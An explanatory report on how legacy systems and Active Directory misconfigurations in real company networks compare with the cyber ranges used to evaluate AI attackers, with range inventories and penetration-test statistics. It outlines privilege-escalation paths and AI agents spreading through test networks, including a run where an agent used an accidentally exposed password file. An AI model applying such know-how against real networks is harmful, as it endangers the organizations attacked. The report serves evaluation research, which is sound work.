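# Legacy systems and misconfigurations in real enterprise networks compared with cyber ranges

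## Enterprise networks, cyber ranges and ways of counting weaknesses

A production network consists of the computers, accounts and connections that an organization uses for its daily work. In an established company, it includes machines from different decades, passwords unchanged for years and permissions whose purpose nobody remembers. A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for training or testing attackers and defenders. To find out whether an AI system could break into a company, researchers mostly test it on a range, then have to judge how well the result applies to real companies.

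That judgment depends a good deal on how a range's weaknesses compare with those of a production network. A weakness here means anything an attacker could use: a software flaw, a weak password, an overly broad permission, or a misconfiguration, which is a setting that leaves a system open even when its software has no flaw.

### How a network accumulates weaknesses

Harrow Fittings is an invented company that makes parts for pipes. In 2004 it has fifteen staff and buys its first server. A contractor installs Active Directory on it, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, computers and permissions of a Windows network. Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* defines a directory as a hierarchical structure that stores information about the objects on a network. For a user account, that information includes a name, a password and a phone number. The accounts and computers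 that one directory governs form a domain, and the server that runs the directory is a domain controller. When somebody at Harrow types a password at any office computer, the domain controller checks it.

The directory also stores permissions, each of which gives an account, or more often a group of accounts, certain rights to a resource. For example, the sales group may read the price list, and the accounting group may change it. The top group is Domain Admins, whose members have administrator rights on every computer in the domain. Microsoft describes them as "all-powerful" within it. Programs have their own accounts, called service accounts, and Harrow's nightly backup program uses one.

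A contractor who cannot work out exactly which permissions a backup program needs may put the program's account in Domain Admins. The backups run, and nobody looks at the account again. Devore (2025), in *Active Directory Hardening Series*, a set of posts on Microsoft's blog, calls this a textbook case of excess privilege. Some administrators did it for convenience or because they were unsure what the application required. Reducing the account's permissions once the program is in use can be very difficult.

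In 2009 Harrow buys a payroll program. A few years later its maker closes, Microsoft stops issuing fixes for the version of Windows the program runs on, and the program will not work on a newer one. The payroll machine is now an end-of-life system, but Harrow needs it to pay everyone's wages, so it stays. Old machines can also weaken the newer ones around them. The payroll software cannot perform a login check that Active Directory requires by default, so an administrator switches the check off for its account. Any user in the domain can then obtain material from which to guess the account's password. The option to switch off the check exists only to support such legacy systems, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

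Then Harrow buys a competitor with sixty staff and its own domain. The administrators link the two domains so that accounts from one can log in to the other. They intend this as a stopgap until they have moved everybody across, but they move only about two thirds. The company moves its email to a cloud service that takes its accounts from the office directory. In 2020 the staff start working from home on laptops, and the administrators put a remote-access server on the internet over a weekend. By 2026 the company has 180 employees, about 250 devices and an IT team of three. *VulnGym* (2026), a simulation for comparing ways of managing vulnerabilities, cites a few dozen to a few hundred networked devices as typical for small and medium-sized enterprises, so Harrow's network is not an unusual size.

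Harrow has built up what engineers call technical debt, which is work that somebody put off to get something running and that the organization still has to do. No single decision was foolish, but access is easier to add than to remove. Devore points out that Active Directory's tool for delegating permissions makes granting them very easy, but has no function for revoking them or for easily seeing what somebody has granted. Devore also says that most domains carry "a couple decades of accumulated delegated access".

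Organizations must also know that access exists before they can remove it. Organizations pay penetration testers such as Maes, who wrote *A Decade of Security Assessments* (2024), to break into their networks and report how they did it. Maes keeps finding the same weaknesses and gives two reasons: large organizations fear the downtime that a change might cause, and some do not know about their weaknesses because they do not commission regular tests. Maes first took over a domain, inside the network of a Belgian city, by following a 2017 blog post step by step, and the post's methods still worked in 2024.

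The debt can also shrink. Devore sees considerable improvement in how organizations handle service accounts and administrator rights on laptops, and finds the worst cases among accounts that predate it. Harrow has nearly all of this debt, though a company started in 2022 might have little.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder first needs initial access, perhaps through a stolen password, an unpatched server or a deceptive email. The first machine or account the intruder controls inside the network is called a foothold. At Harrow, it might be a salesperson's laptop with no special rights.

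Every user in Active Directory has enough permission to look for weaknesses in it and exploit them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. Intruders commonly begin by mapping the directory, and some come to understand it better than its owners do. They then look for credentials with more privileges and use them to move from machine to machine. Their aim is control of the domain, which gives them access to nearly everything else, often including cloud accounts. The chain of weaknesses and permissions that leads from the initial foothold to the target is called an attack path.

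Devore gives an invented example of how quickly an intruder can get from one server to the whole domain. The intruder takes over a file server at three in the morning. At nine, an administrator checks a domain administrator account out of a secure password vault, using a second login factor, as good practice requires. At eleven the administrator logs in to the file server to adjust some folder permissions. A minute later the intruder has the account's credential, and by half past eleven a copy of the credentials of every user in the domain. After taking over the file server, the intruder needed no software flaw, only for a domain administrator to log in to it. Maes reports that in real engagements, too, most takeovers have very little to do with exploiting software vulnerabilities and rely on misconfigurations in Active Directory.

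### What a cyber range is, and why AI attackers meet one first

*Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organization's local network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Most are used to train people. Testing AI models on them is newer and grew out of capture-the-flag challenges, simpler exercises in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server and retrieves a hidden string of text.

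Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, wanted something larger than capture-the-flag challenges. These involve at best a handful of small virtual systems that can all see one another, so the player has little to explore. In a range, the attacker has to cross several separate parts of a network, backtrack, and use in one place what it learned in another. AISI's ranges start after initial access, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes them as networks that experts build, with vulnerabilities arranged into sequential attack chains. These weaknesses are seeded, meaning that the builders put them there on purpose.

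A cyber range can be very uniform. The test network for *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a system that learns to defend networks, has eight hosts, all running the same current release of one operating system. The researchers installed four classes of vulnerability on it. Harrow is far less uniform.

Researchers can test on a live enterprise network, but doing so is risky. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. They warn that a large scan can slow a service until its users lose it, an attack on a database can destroy records, and a working exploit can expose private data. Because the agents were also unreliable, a researcher watched each one the whole time, ready to stop it, while a member of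 the university's IT department monitored the network. Few companies would agree to this for research. A live network also changes during testing, as this one did when the university's staff patched what the testers found. On a cyber range, researchers can rebuild the network and repeat the same attack.

There is also a case for isolation. OpenAI paused some of its training of frontier models for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, after an incident that involved what it has called "exploiting Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. Testing a copy of a real system is a middle option. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

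### Three measures of weakness

"How weak is this network?" can mean how many weaknesses exist, whether any chain of them reaches the target, or how easily an attacker can find that chain. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though the answers can conflict.

An example network has ten hosts: five workstations, a file server, an internal web server, a backup server, an old payroll machine and a domain controller. An intruder has access to one workstation as an ordinary user and wants a domain administrator account. Three versions of this example follow.

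In Network A, the payroll machine has twelve unpatched flaws. The network has eight other weaknesses: outdated programs on three workstations, a test account with an obvious password on the web server, and four shared folders that anybody can write to. But no administrator logs in to these machines, no password works in two places, and nothing important runs from the shared folders. An intruder can take over the payroll machine in an afternoon and will still be an ordinary domain user.

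Network B has only three weaknesses, and each leads to the next. The backup program's service account has a guessable password, the account has unneeded administrator rights on the file server, and a domain administrator logs in to that server for routine chores.

Network C has all twenty of A's weaknesses and the same three-step path as B, except at the start. The service account's password is long and random, but somebody once typed it into a spreadsheet that is now one of 60,000 files in the shared folders.

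| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Weaknesses per host | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Paths to domain administrator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps on the shortest path | none | 3 | 3 |
| Openings to try from the foothold | 9, all dead ends | 1 | 10, of which 9 are dead ends |

An auditor who counted weaknesses would rank Network B the safest by a wide margin, yet it is the first to be compromised. Counts mislead here because the twelve flaws on the payroll machine in Network A all give an intruder the same access, and that access does not lead to the target. If the target were the payroll records, an intruder could reach them in a single step.

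Security researchers measure paths using an attack graph, a diagram of the steps that weaknesses allow between machines and accounts. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) lists metrics such as the length of the shortest path, the number of paths and their mean length. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) explains that such metrics account for reachability between hosts, which a list of flaws omits. They distinguish A from B but not B from C, since B and C each have one path of three steps.

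What differs between B and C is the search. Say the intruder tries openings in random order. In B there is only one to try. In C the right one comes on average after $(10+1)/2 = 5.5$ tries. Without an alarm this costs only time. Now let each try carry a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. The intruder gets past the first step unnoticed 90 percent of the time in B, and in C

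$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.9^k \approx 0.59,$$

or 59 percent of the time. The extra dirt in C has made it somewhat safer. Real intruders do not choose at random, of course, and a good one would try the likeliest opening first. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) makes a related objection to the shortest-path measure: an attacker's skills and tools may lead to a different route from the shortest. So ease of finding belongs to a network and an attacker together, and it can change with every new AI model while the network stays as it was.

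In the university test, ten professionals found 49 valid vulnerabilities between them on a network of 8,000 hosts. Each found at least one that gave system or administrator access to some part of the network. But only two of the vulnerabilities were found by most of the testers, and most of the others were found by only one or two people each. Any particular vulnerability was therefore usually hard to find, even though finding some serious weakness was easy.

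Putting vulnerable machines on one network does not guarantee an attack path between them. *RangeFactory* (2026), a program that assembles ranges automatically from known vulnerabilities, rejected 21,949 of its own proposals, or 92.3 percent, because the pieces would not work together. That figure depends on RangeFactory's templates and is weak evidence about company networks. Every range the program keeps comes with a working attack that reaches the objectives, so an AI agent inside one is looking for a path that certainly exists.

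### Two opposed expectations

Some expect production networks to be easier to attack than ranges because they contain more old systems and misconfigurations. Maes calls the internal infrastructure of organizations "a breeding ground for vulnerabilities" and names misconfigurations, outdated operating systems and insecure old protocols still in use. Maes's evidence is one tester's experience and the agreement of colleagues, all of whom see the networks of clients who paid for a test. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, gives this view some support. It says that the relationships between users and systems in Active Directory are opaque, that organizations overlook them, and that intruders exploit them, sometimes in trivial ways. If Harrow has twenty paths to domain administrator where a range has one, an attacker can miss most of them and still succeed.

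The other expectation is that production networks are harder to attack than ranges, because they are defended, large and untidy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) calls its own ranges "easier targets" because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders instead of passive vulnerable systems. Ghanem describes attacking a corporate network as an open-ended exploration in which the attacker must avoid getting caught and may chain several vulnerabilities together without getting anywhere. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) adds that results from ranges do not settle how AI agents would perform where "vulnerability density is not guaranteed".

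The testers and the range builders are mostly using different measures. The testers mean how many weaknesses a network has and how often some chain of them works, while the range builders mean how hard it is to find those weaknesses and avoid setting off alarms along the way. Both could be right about Harrow, which might have twenty paths to domain administrator hidden among 250 devices and an outside firm that watches for alerts at night. If that firm's contract lapsed in 2023, though, alerts at night might go unnoticed.

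## What the ranges used to test AI attackers contain

The builders of a cyber range know of at least one path to its domain administrator account because they made it, whereas Harrow's managers would have to pay somebody to find out how many paths lead to theirs. The builders' descriptions are therefore good evidence of what a range contains, although they can omit weaknesses introduced by accident. Researchers have described five ranges, or families of ranges, in enough detail to inventory.

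### The inventories

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a model of a technology company's network from CYBER RANGES, a firm that runs exercises for armed forces, governments and companies. The network has about 20 hosts in seven segments separated by firewalls. The hosts include mail servers, Linux firewalls, a load balancer and three workstations running Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting for most customers in October 2025. The Active Directory domain has 22 user accounts, so most of the staff would have no computer, which would be unusual in a real technology company.

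The seeded weaknesses mostly concern passwords. The network equipment and the monitoring system have preset passwords, some passwords work on several services, and a setting on the domain controller stores passwords in a recoverable form. Security software watches eight of the machines. The scenario also contains malware and other traces of an earlier intrusion, and the defending side gets half an hour to clean up before the attack starts. The number of hosts is a little uncertain. One run in which the agents took over twelve machines was recorded as 100 percent, while *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 in the same scenario. Presumably the remaining machines were never targets.

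*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest inventory, with the operating system and planted weaknesses of every machine. Its network, FakeCorp, has 33 virtual machines: 25 Linux servers, workstations and machines for heavy computation, four Windows servers, and four that imitate small devices such as a printer and a camera. The Linux versions go back to 2016. The oldest Windows machine runs Server 2008 R2, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. The list has no domain controller or Windows workstation.

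Each FakeCorp machine has a planned way in, and 22 have a second weakness that gives the intruder full control. Excluding two logins given to the attacker, that makes 53 planted steps, or 1.6 per machine. The way into five of the machines is a password from another machine. The weaknesses come from three published lists: a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, a ranking of common errors in web applications, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of intruders' techniques. Three machines have flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the tested model was trained.

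The RangeBench benchmark consists of ranges that the program *RangeFactory* assembles from a stock of 239 known vulnerabilities, dating from 2010 to 2026, in 122 products. Each vulnerability comes ready to run in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs but shares the host computer's operating system. Every range has three layers, each with one vulnerable machine, and the attacker has to get through the layers in order. The other machines run background services that have no part in the planned attack.

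The benchmark has 1,148 ranges but only 287 different attacks, because each attack appears in four network sizes of about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. All the machines run Linux. The researchers do not claim to cover Windows domains, cloud accounts or attacks that branch. Harrow's worst weakness, a backup account with far too many rights in Active Directory, could not occur in any of these ranges.

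*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI defender on two ranges that join an office network to industrial equipment. One has ten office hosts and six controllers for power distribution. The other has 54 office hosts and a single controller for a water tank. Both have a Windows domain with two domain controllers, separate segments for departments such as finance and engineering, and working security monitoring. The main planted weakness is a badly configured template in the service that issues digital certificates, which can be used in place of passwords. The template lets an ordinary user obtain a certificate in an administrator's name. *BlueSTAR* describes this misconfiguration as widespread in real companies, citing the security firm SpecterOps.

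The last of the five is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free, downloadable lab. Its creator, a penetration tester known as Mayfly, told Help Net Security in *GOAD* that the idea came from needing a place at work to test a newly published flaw and train new colleagues. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, an announcement of the second version by the creator, mayfly277, describes five Windows machines and lists about thirty features and techniques to practice on them, or about six per machine. These are not counts of weaknesses, because some entries are only features and several techniques can depend on one weakness. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, the documentation for a tool that deploys such labs, quotes a description of GOAD as a lab "with a maximum of vulns".

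Researchers often use GOAD to test AI attackers. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) used it to test an autonomous attacker, *PentestJudge* (2025) used it for a method of grading such attackers, and *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used it for a benchmark.

In the table, a dash means that the builders' description of the range does not report the item.

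| Range | Hosts | User accounts | Operating systems | Planted weaknesses | Defenses | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balassone and colleagues, enterprise scenario | about 20 | 22 | Windows 10, Linux; most versions — | preset and reused passwords, one weak directory setting; total — | monitoring on 8 machines, AI defender | — |
| Guan and colleagues, FakeCorp | 33 | — | Linux from 2016 to 2024; Windows Server 2008 R2 to 2022 | 53 steps, at least one weakness on every host | — | — |
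| RangeBench, from *RangeFactory* | about 7 to 50 | — | Linux containers | 3 per range | — | — |
| Boboila and colleagues, two ranges | 10 and 54, plus industrial controllers | — | Windows and Linux; versions — | certificate misconfiguration; total — | monitoring, AI defender | — |
| GOAD | 5 | "numerous" | Windows Server 2016 and 2019 | about 30 listed features and techniques; total — | antivirus on some machines | yes |

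None of the five gives the age of its passwords, the number of accounts without an owner, or the number of permissions in its directory. For Harrow, those would be among the first things to ask about.

Only GOAD is reported to simulate users. Happe and Cito explain that its machines produce periodic network traffic as if people were working on them, because some common attacks depend on intercepting that traffic. The file server takeover in Devore's example required an administrator to log in, so it could not happen on a range where nobody does. Ghanem said that, as of early 2025, AISI's ranges did not test attacks through users inside the network.

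### What the builders' choices do to weakness density

A range that nobody can solve can't be used to measure success, so builders check that each range has a working attack route. *RangeFactory* does this by having an AI agent attack each finished range with instructions for every step. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. A second model retried 150 of the rejected ranges and solved 12, so failing did not prove that a range was unsolvable. The benchmark is therefore somewhat biased towards routes that one AI model could follow.

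The same researchers measured how often a working attack route appears by accident. When they picked three vulnerabilities at random and placed them one behind another, 88.5 percent of the resulting networks ran properly, but the attack worked from end to end in only 4 percent. When the program first checked that each step would give the attacker the kind of access the next one needed, the attack worked in 43.5 percent. When it also checked practical requirements recorded in earlier attacks, such as the tools each one uses, the attack worked in 60 percent. Accidental routes may well be more common in Active Directory, since a reused password needs no special conditions on the next machine, but nobody has run the same experiment there.

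Because the builder guarantees a path, weakness density stated per route is at least one in these ranges. They never include a network like Network A from the earlier example, which has no path.

Building a machine takes work, so most machines in a range give the attacker something to do. FakeCorp has a planned route into each of its 33 hosts. Ghanem complains that ranges for training people do little to confuse the player about what there is to do. Giving most hosts a purpose raises the number of weaknesses per host. Harrow has about 250 devices, and to match FakeCorp's density it would need some 400 usable weaknesses, spread across every printer and laptop.

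RangeBench allows a direct test of this because its ranges come in four sizes, each with the same three vulnerable machines among a different number of others. Vulnerable machines make up about 43 percent of hosts in the smallest networks and 6 percent in the largest. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four models tested, completed 60.8 percent of the smallest ranges and 50.2 percent of the largest, and its median number of actions rose from 104 to 177. The other three models' completion rates also fell by about ten percentage points.

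I would expect the loss to be larger in practice, for two reasons.

The researchers compared the sizes only in runs where the agent knew from the start which services were vulnerable and to what, so it had little searching to do. These ranges also have no penalty for a wrong attempt. The four models' results are close, but each model attacked every range only once, and the researchers' cautious margin of error for Kimi-K3 spans a loss of 27 points to a gain of 5.

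The software in a range is freshly installed, even when the version is old. FakeCorp's Server 2008 R2 machine has the flaw that the WannaCry worm used in 2017, as a neglected machine in a real company might. But it hasn't had fifteen years of administrators logging in, nobody has given it rights on other machines to get a backup working, and it has no forgotten accounts. A network newly built by a script has nothing like the "couple decades" of delegated access that Devore describes. Fresh installation therefore lowers weakness density, especially when measured per account.

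Range builders can partly imitate an old network. GOAD, for example, includes a password written in an account's description, as a hurried administrator might leave it, and access rights that let one user take over another's account. But someone has to think of each flaw and add it. Harrow's half-finished merger, with a third of the accounts in the wrong domain, would be tedious to build and hard to explain to a player.

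**The weaknesses come from published lists.** The lists give a builder some assurance that each weakness is real, but they don't show how often it occurs or which weaknesses occur together. FakeCorp contains eleven flaws from the US government's catalog. If each survived in one company network in ten, independently of the others, only one network in a hundred billion would contain all eleven. A company that neglects one flaw tends to neglect others, so a badly run company could easily have several, but it is hard to imagine all eleven on 33 machines.

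Published weaknesses are also easier to exploit once an attacker has recognized them, since descriptions and often working attacks are public. In RangeBench, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 percent of the ranges when given only an entry address and an objective, and 20.1 percent when also given a map of the network. It completed 55.7 percent when it was also given the vulnerable services, the names of their flaws and the credentials it needed. This last step combines several kinds of help, and the researchers add that the model may have known the flaws from its training. Still, most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what is wrong with which machine, which is the third measure described earlier, ease of finding.

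Knowing the flaws did not make the attacks easy. With this information, Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 73.8 percent of runs, the first two in 64.2 percent and all three in 55.7 percent. Across the four models, between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that took the first machine did not go on to take all three.

Solutions to GOAD are also online, so models may have learned them in training. Happe and Cito searched their logs for signs that the models already knew the answers, such as using a password before finding it, and found none. Their models dated from 2024, and newer models may have been trained on more of the walkthroughs.

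Guaranteed routes and purposeful hosts make a range denser than a typical company network is likely to be, but fresh installation leaves it with fewer permissions and stale accounts. Published lists mostly affect how easily an attacker can recognize a weakness.

### Why builders keep ranges clean

One good reason builders don't make their ranges as messy as Harrow is that experiments need to be repeatable. Guan and colleagues ran 15 experiments on separate copies of FakeCorp, each lasting seven days, and could compare them only if the copies were the same. Even so, a setup error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs, so the researchers calculated the success rate for that machine from the other five. In a further run, a file containing the network's management passwords was accidentally included with the test software. The agent found it and spread much faster, and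 the researchers left that run out of the main results. Such a file is a fault in an experiment, though Harrow could easily have one on a shared drive as one more weakness.

Computing requirements also limit what ranges contain. *RangeFactory* needs about 26 minutes of machine time for each range it keeps, including failed attempts, and using small Linux containers holds the time down. Windows machines need more resources. GOAD's creator ran its five on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and doubted that 16 would be enough. They run on free trial copies of Windows, which last 180 days. After that, according to the project's documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, the user must enter a license or rebuild the lab. A network that uses only the free copies is therefore never more than six months old.

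Skilled labor for building ranges is scarcer than computer memory. Ghanem thinks that many good ranges do not get built because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, and that this is probably a good thing. Even companies' own staging copies tend to fall out of date, because engineers would rather spend the time securing the live system. Generating ranges with programs saves labor, but the resulting ranges are less coherent. In a real office, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network, and Ghanem says this sort of connection is very hard to produce except by designing the range as a whole.

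Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge only requires a computer to compare the agent's answer with the hidden string. On the CYBER RANGES scenarios, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines on which the agent gained full control. Either method works best when the builder knows all the routes an attacker could take. GOAD's maintainers keep adding vulnerabilities, so its published diagrams omit some of the possible routes. Happe and Cito judged the diagrams unsuitable as a fixed baseline and relied largely on reading the logs. A range with twenty years of accidental permissions would have many more undocumented routes.

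### Claims to realism

Anyone can inspect the GOAD lab, but opinions of its realism differ. Happe and Cito chose it for its realism, arguing that simpler test networks leave out features such as lockout after too many wrong passwords, exploits that sometimes crash their target, and users' daily activity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Supported Pentesting* (2025) also uses GOAD but cautions that it may not reflect common practice in organizations with well-established security policies. Both views can be right, because the first is about how the network behaves and the second is about how many security holes it has.

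Vendors of commercial ranges publish much less about them. SpecterOps sells ranges for testing AI models, and AISI credits it with designing and building the ones used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps promises "production-like conditions with known completion paths" and scenarios taken from real engagements, its "greatest hits", but doesn't say how many hosts, accounts or weaknesses the ranges contain. Its datasheet repeats these claims and also lacks an inventory. The firm CYBER RANGES does not publish its scenarios either, and a non-disclosure agreement prevented Balassone and colleagues from naming the machines. An employee of the firm co-wrote both papers that used them.

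Even if the claim about real engagements is true, it is weak evidence that a range has a realistic density of attack paths. Suppose a firm tests fifty clients, finds one memorable path in each, and puts five of those paths into a single range. Every path is authentic, but the range has five times as many memorable paths as any one client's network. The paths testers remember are also ones that worked, so a collection of them leaves out the time spent on dead ends.

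Boboila and colleagues say more specifically that they configured their ranges to reflect real companies, citing standard segmentation, security tools that real organizations use, and attack techniques from documented intrusions. This supports the realism of the layout and the kinds of weakness, but not of the number of weaknesses or the number of accounts that can reach the certificate service. Their evidence that the certificate misconfiguration is common also comes from SpecterOps, which sees the networks of its own clients.

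Checking such claims would require taking the same measurements on ranges and company networks. A vendor could run one directory-mapping tool over its range and a sample of ordinary company networks, then publish the number of accounts, the age of the passwords, the share of accounts with a path to domain administrator and the length of the shortest path. The sample would have to include companies that did not come to the vendor for help. SpecterOps is unusually well placed to do this because it makes BloodHound, a widely used tool of this kind. Vendors could also have the same penetration testers attack a range and a few company networks, and record how much time they spent on routes that led nowhere. Publishing these figures would not reveal the solution to any scenario.

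## Penetration tests: how often and how fast testers take over a network

Security firms and government agencies attack working networks with their owners' permission, and some publish how often they succeed. Their reported rates of domain takeover range from about a fifth of attempts to every network tested. Some of this variation comes from differences between the networks, but much of it comes from how the testers work and what they count.

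### How an internal test runs

Suppose Harrow Fittings hires a tester for five working days. They first agree on a scope, which sets the parts of the network the tester may attack, the machines that are off limits, and the hours when the tester may try anything risky. Harrow puts the payroll machine off limits because a crash in the last week of the month would leave 180 people unpaid. One manager knows the dates and can stop the test with a phone call.

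In an internal test, the client gives the tester access from inside the network. Harrow provides a laptop with an ordinary user account, a starting position testers call "assume breach". Other clients provide only a network socket in a meeting room, and the tester has to spend the first hours or days finding a password that works.

Suppose a tester maps the directory on Monday, guesses the backup program's password on Tuesday and is a domain administrator by that evening. The time to domain administrator is two days, counted from when the tester received the laptop. Some testers stop there, take a screenshot as proof and write the report. Others spend the three days left before the test ends on Friday looking for a second route, or going after something the client cares about more, such as customer records.

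An external test starts from the internet with no access, and success usually means getting inside the network. A red-team exercise may start there too, but it lasts weeks or months and targets particular systems. The testers try to stay hidden because the client also wants to know whether its staff will notice them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a kind in which the red team first gets in and avoids detection for as long as it can, then later tries to trigger a response.

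In an automated attack simulation, a program rather than a human attacker runs a set of known attacker actions on the live network and records whether the security products blocked each one, logged it or raised an alert. Picus Security sells such a program, and its customers run the simulations themselves on their production networks (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*).

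### How often testers succeed

The highest rates come from Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm. In 2023, its testers could have seized full control of the IT infrastructure at every company where they ran an internal test, according to EC MEA, a trade publication. Only 4 percent of organizations could keep outside attackers off their internal network. Prokhorov, an analyst at the firm, also puts the rate of full control at 100 percent for 2022, among organizations where testers had reached the internal network. In an older round of external tests, the firm got into the local network at 93 percent of organizations, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can penetrate local networks in just 30 minutes*.

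Prokhorov writes that clients who commission tests regularly and act on the results end up more secure, but a takeover rate of 100 percent can't show differences in security between networks. The result is still hard to attribute to luck. If testers could take over only 86 percent of such clients' networks, a firm would have about a one in twenty chance of taking over 20 out of 20.

Automated simulations produce much lower rates. Picus Security's *40% of Environments are Vulnerable to Full Take Over* (2024) drew on more than 136 million simulated attacks and reported paths to domain administrator in 40 percent of the tested environments. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering the next year's edition, reported that domain administrator compromises had fallen from 24 percent in 2024 to 19 percent, and access to domain administrator accounts from 40 percent in 2024 to 22 percent.

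The gap may come from a difference in what is counted, such as networks or attacks. If a program attacks ten networks five times each, and reaches a domain administrator account three times in each of four networks and never in the other six, it has succeeded in 40 percent of networks (4 of 10) but 24 percent of attacks (12 of 50). The 136 million figure doesn't show how precise either rate is, because it counts single actions, and one customer can run thousands of them.

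Picus's 2026 Blue Report is based on 338 million attacks simulated from January to June. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that security products blocked 69 percent of them, up from 62 percent in 2025 and the same as in 2024. Neither Underhill nor Mitchell gives a takeover rate for 2026, and it can't be reliably estimated from the share of attacks blocked. That share fell between 2024 and 2025, yet takeovers also became rarer. This can happen when defenses improve at the few steps a takeover depends on. SiliconANGLE attributes the drop in takeovers to better defenses against movement between machines and better network segmentation.

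CISA publishes no takeover rate for its yearly risk and vulnerability assessments, which it conducts at federal agencies, private organizations and state, local, tribal and territorial governments (CISA, *Cyber Assessments*). It counted 121 assessments in fiscal 2022 (CISA, 2023) and 143 in fiscal 2023 (CISA, 2024). The closest it comes to giving a rate is a remark in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual for most" of its red-team engagements.

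| Tests | Starting position | What counted as success | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies, older external tests | internet | reaching the local network | 93% | TechRadar |
| Positive Technologies, 2023, external | internet | reaching the internal network | 96% | EC MEA |
| Positive Technologies, 2023, internal | inside the network | full control possible | 100% | EC MEA |
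| Picus, 2024, simulation | inside the network | a path to domain administrator, per environment | 40% | Picus Security |
| Picus, 2024, simulation | inside the network | domain administrator compromise | 24% | SiliconANGLE |
| Picus, 2025, simulation | inside the network | domain administrator compromise | 19% | SiliconANGLE |

### The weaknesses testers use

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) lists how its testers got in, giving 41.28 percent for "valid accounts", meaning that testers logged in with a real user's credentials, and 26.30 percent for links in phishing emails. CISA describes each percentage as a technique's success rate across 145 assessments (143 in its announcement). Taken literally, this means that real credentials worked in about four out of ten organizations.

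The percentages for initial access appear to be shares of all successful entries rather than success rates across organizations. They add up to 100, which success rates would do only by coincidence. They also fit a total of 327 entries, of which valid accounts made up 135 (41.28 percent) and phishing links 86 (26.30 percent). The percentages for the other ten stages of attack in the document can be converted to counts in the same way, and no technique's count exceeds 145, the number of assessments, as one would expect if testers counted a technique at most once per assessment. In that case, valid accounts worked in 93 percent of assessments and phishing links in 59 percent.

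These results come from CISA's clients, and *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* warns that the sample is too small to give a rigorous statistical picture of American organizations. It also does not separate passwords that testers guessed or stole from any that a client supplied for an internal test.

The best-known list of what testers find comes from NSA and CISA (2023), the first being the US National Security Agency. It draws on the work of the two agencies' red teams, which attack, and blue teams, which help defend. Field Effect's *Top misconfigurations of 2022 revealed by the NSA and CISA* (2023) sets out the ten entries, to which the explanations below are additions:

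1. Default configurations, such as a preset password that nobody changed.
2. Improper separation of user and administrator privilege. Harrow's backup account is an example.
3. Insufficient internal network monitoring.
4. Lack of network segmentation, so that one compromised machine can reach all the others.
5. Poor patch management.
6. Bypass of system access controls, for example by logging in with a stolen scrambled password without ever decoding it.
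7. Weak or misconfigured multifactor authentication, the second check after a password.
8. Insufficient access control lists on network shares and services, which leaves files open to people who don't need them.
9. Poor credential hygiene, such as weak passwords or passwords in plain text files.
10. Unrestricted code execution, meaning that staff computers will run any program.

Only the fifth is mainly about software flaws, which agrees with Maes's experience that most takeovers depend on misconfigurations. The agencies don't report how common each entry is, so we can't tell from the list how many of them a typical network has. But CISA (2023) says that they illustrate systemic weaknesses in many large organizations, including some with mature security. The *RangeFactory* benchmark has only software vulnerabilities, so an AI agent's score on it is weak evidence of whether the agent could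 exploit most of the weaknesses on this list.

### A three-month exercise

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team exercise of about three months that CISA ran at the request of a US critical infrastructure organization. The red team started with no inside knowledge and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the malicious programs, but a security control the team had not discovered stopped them from working.

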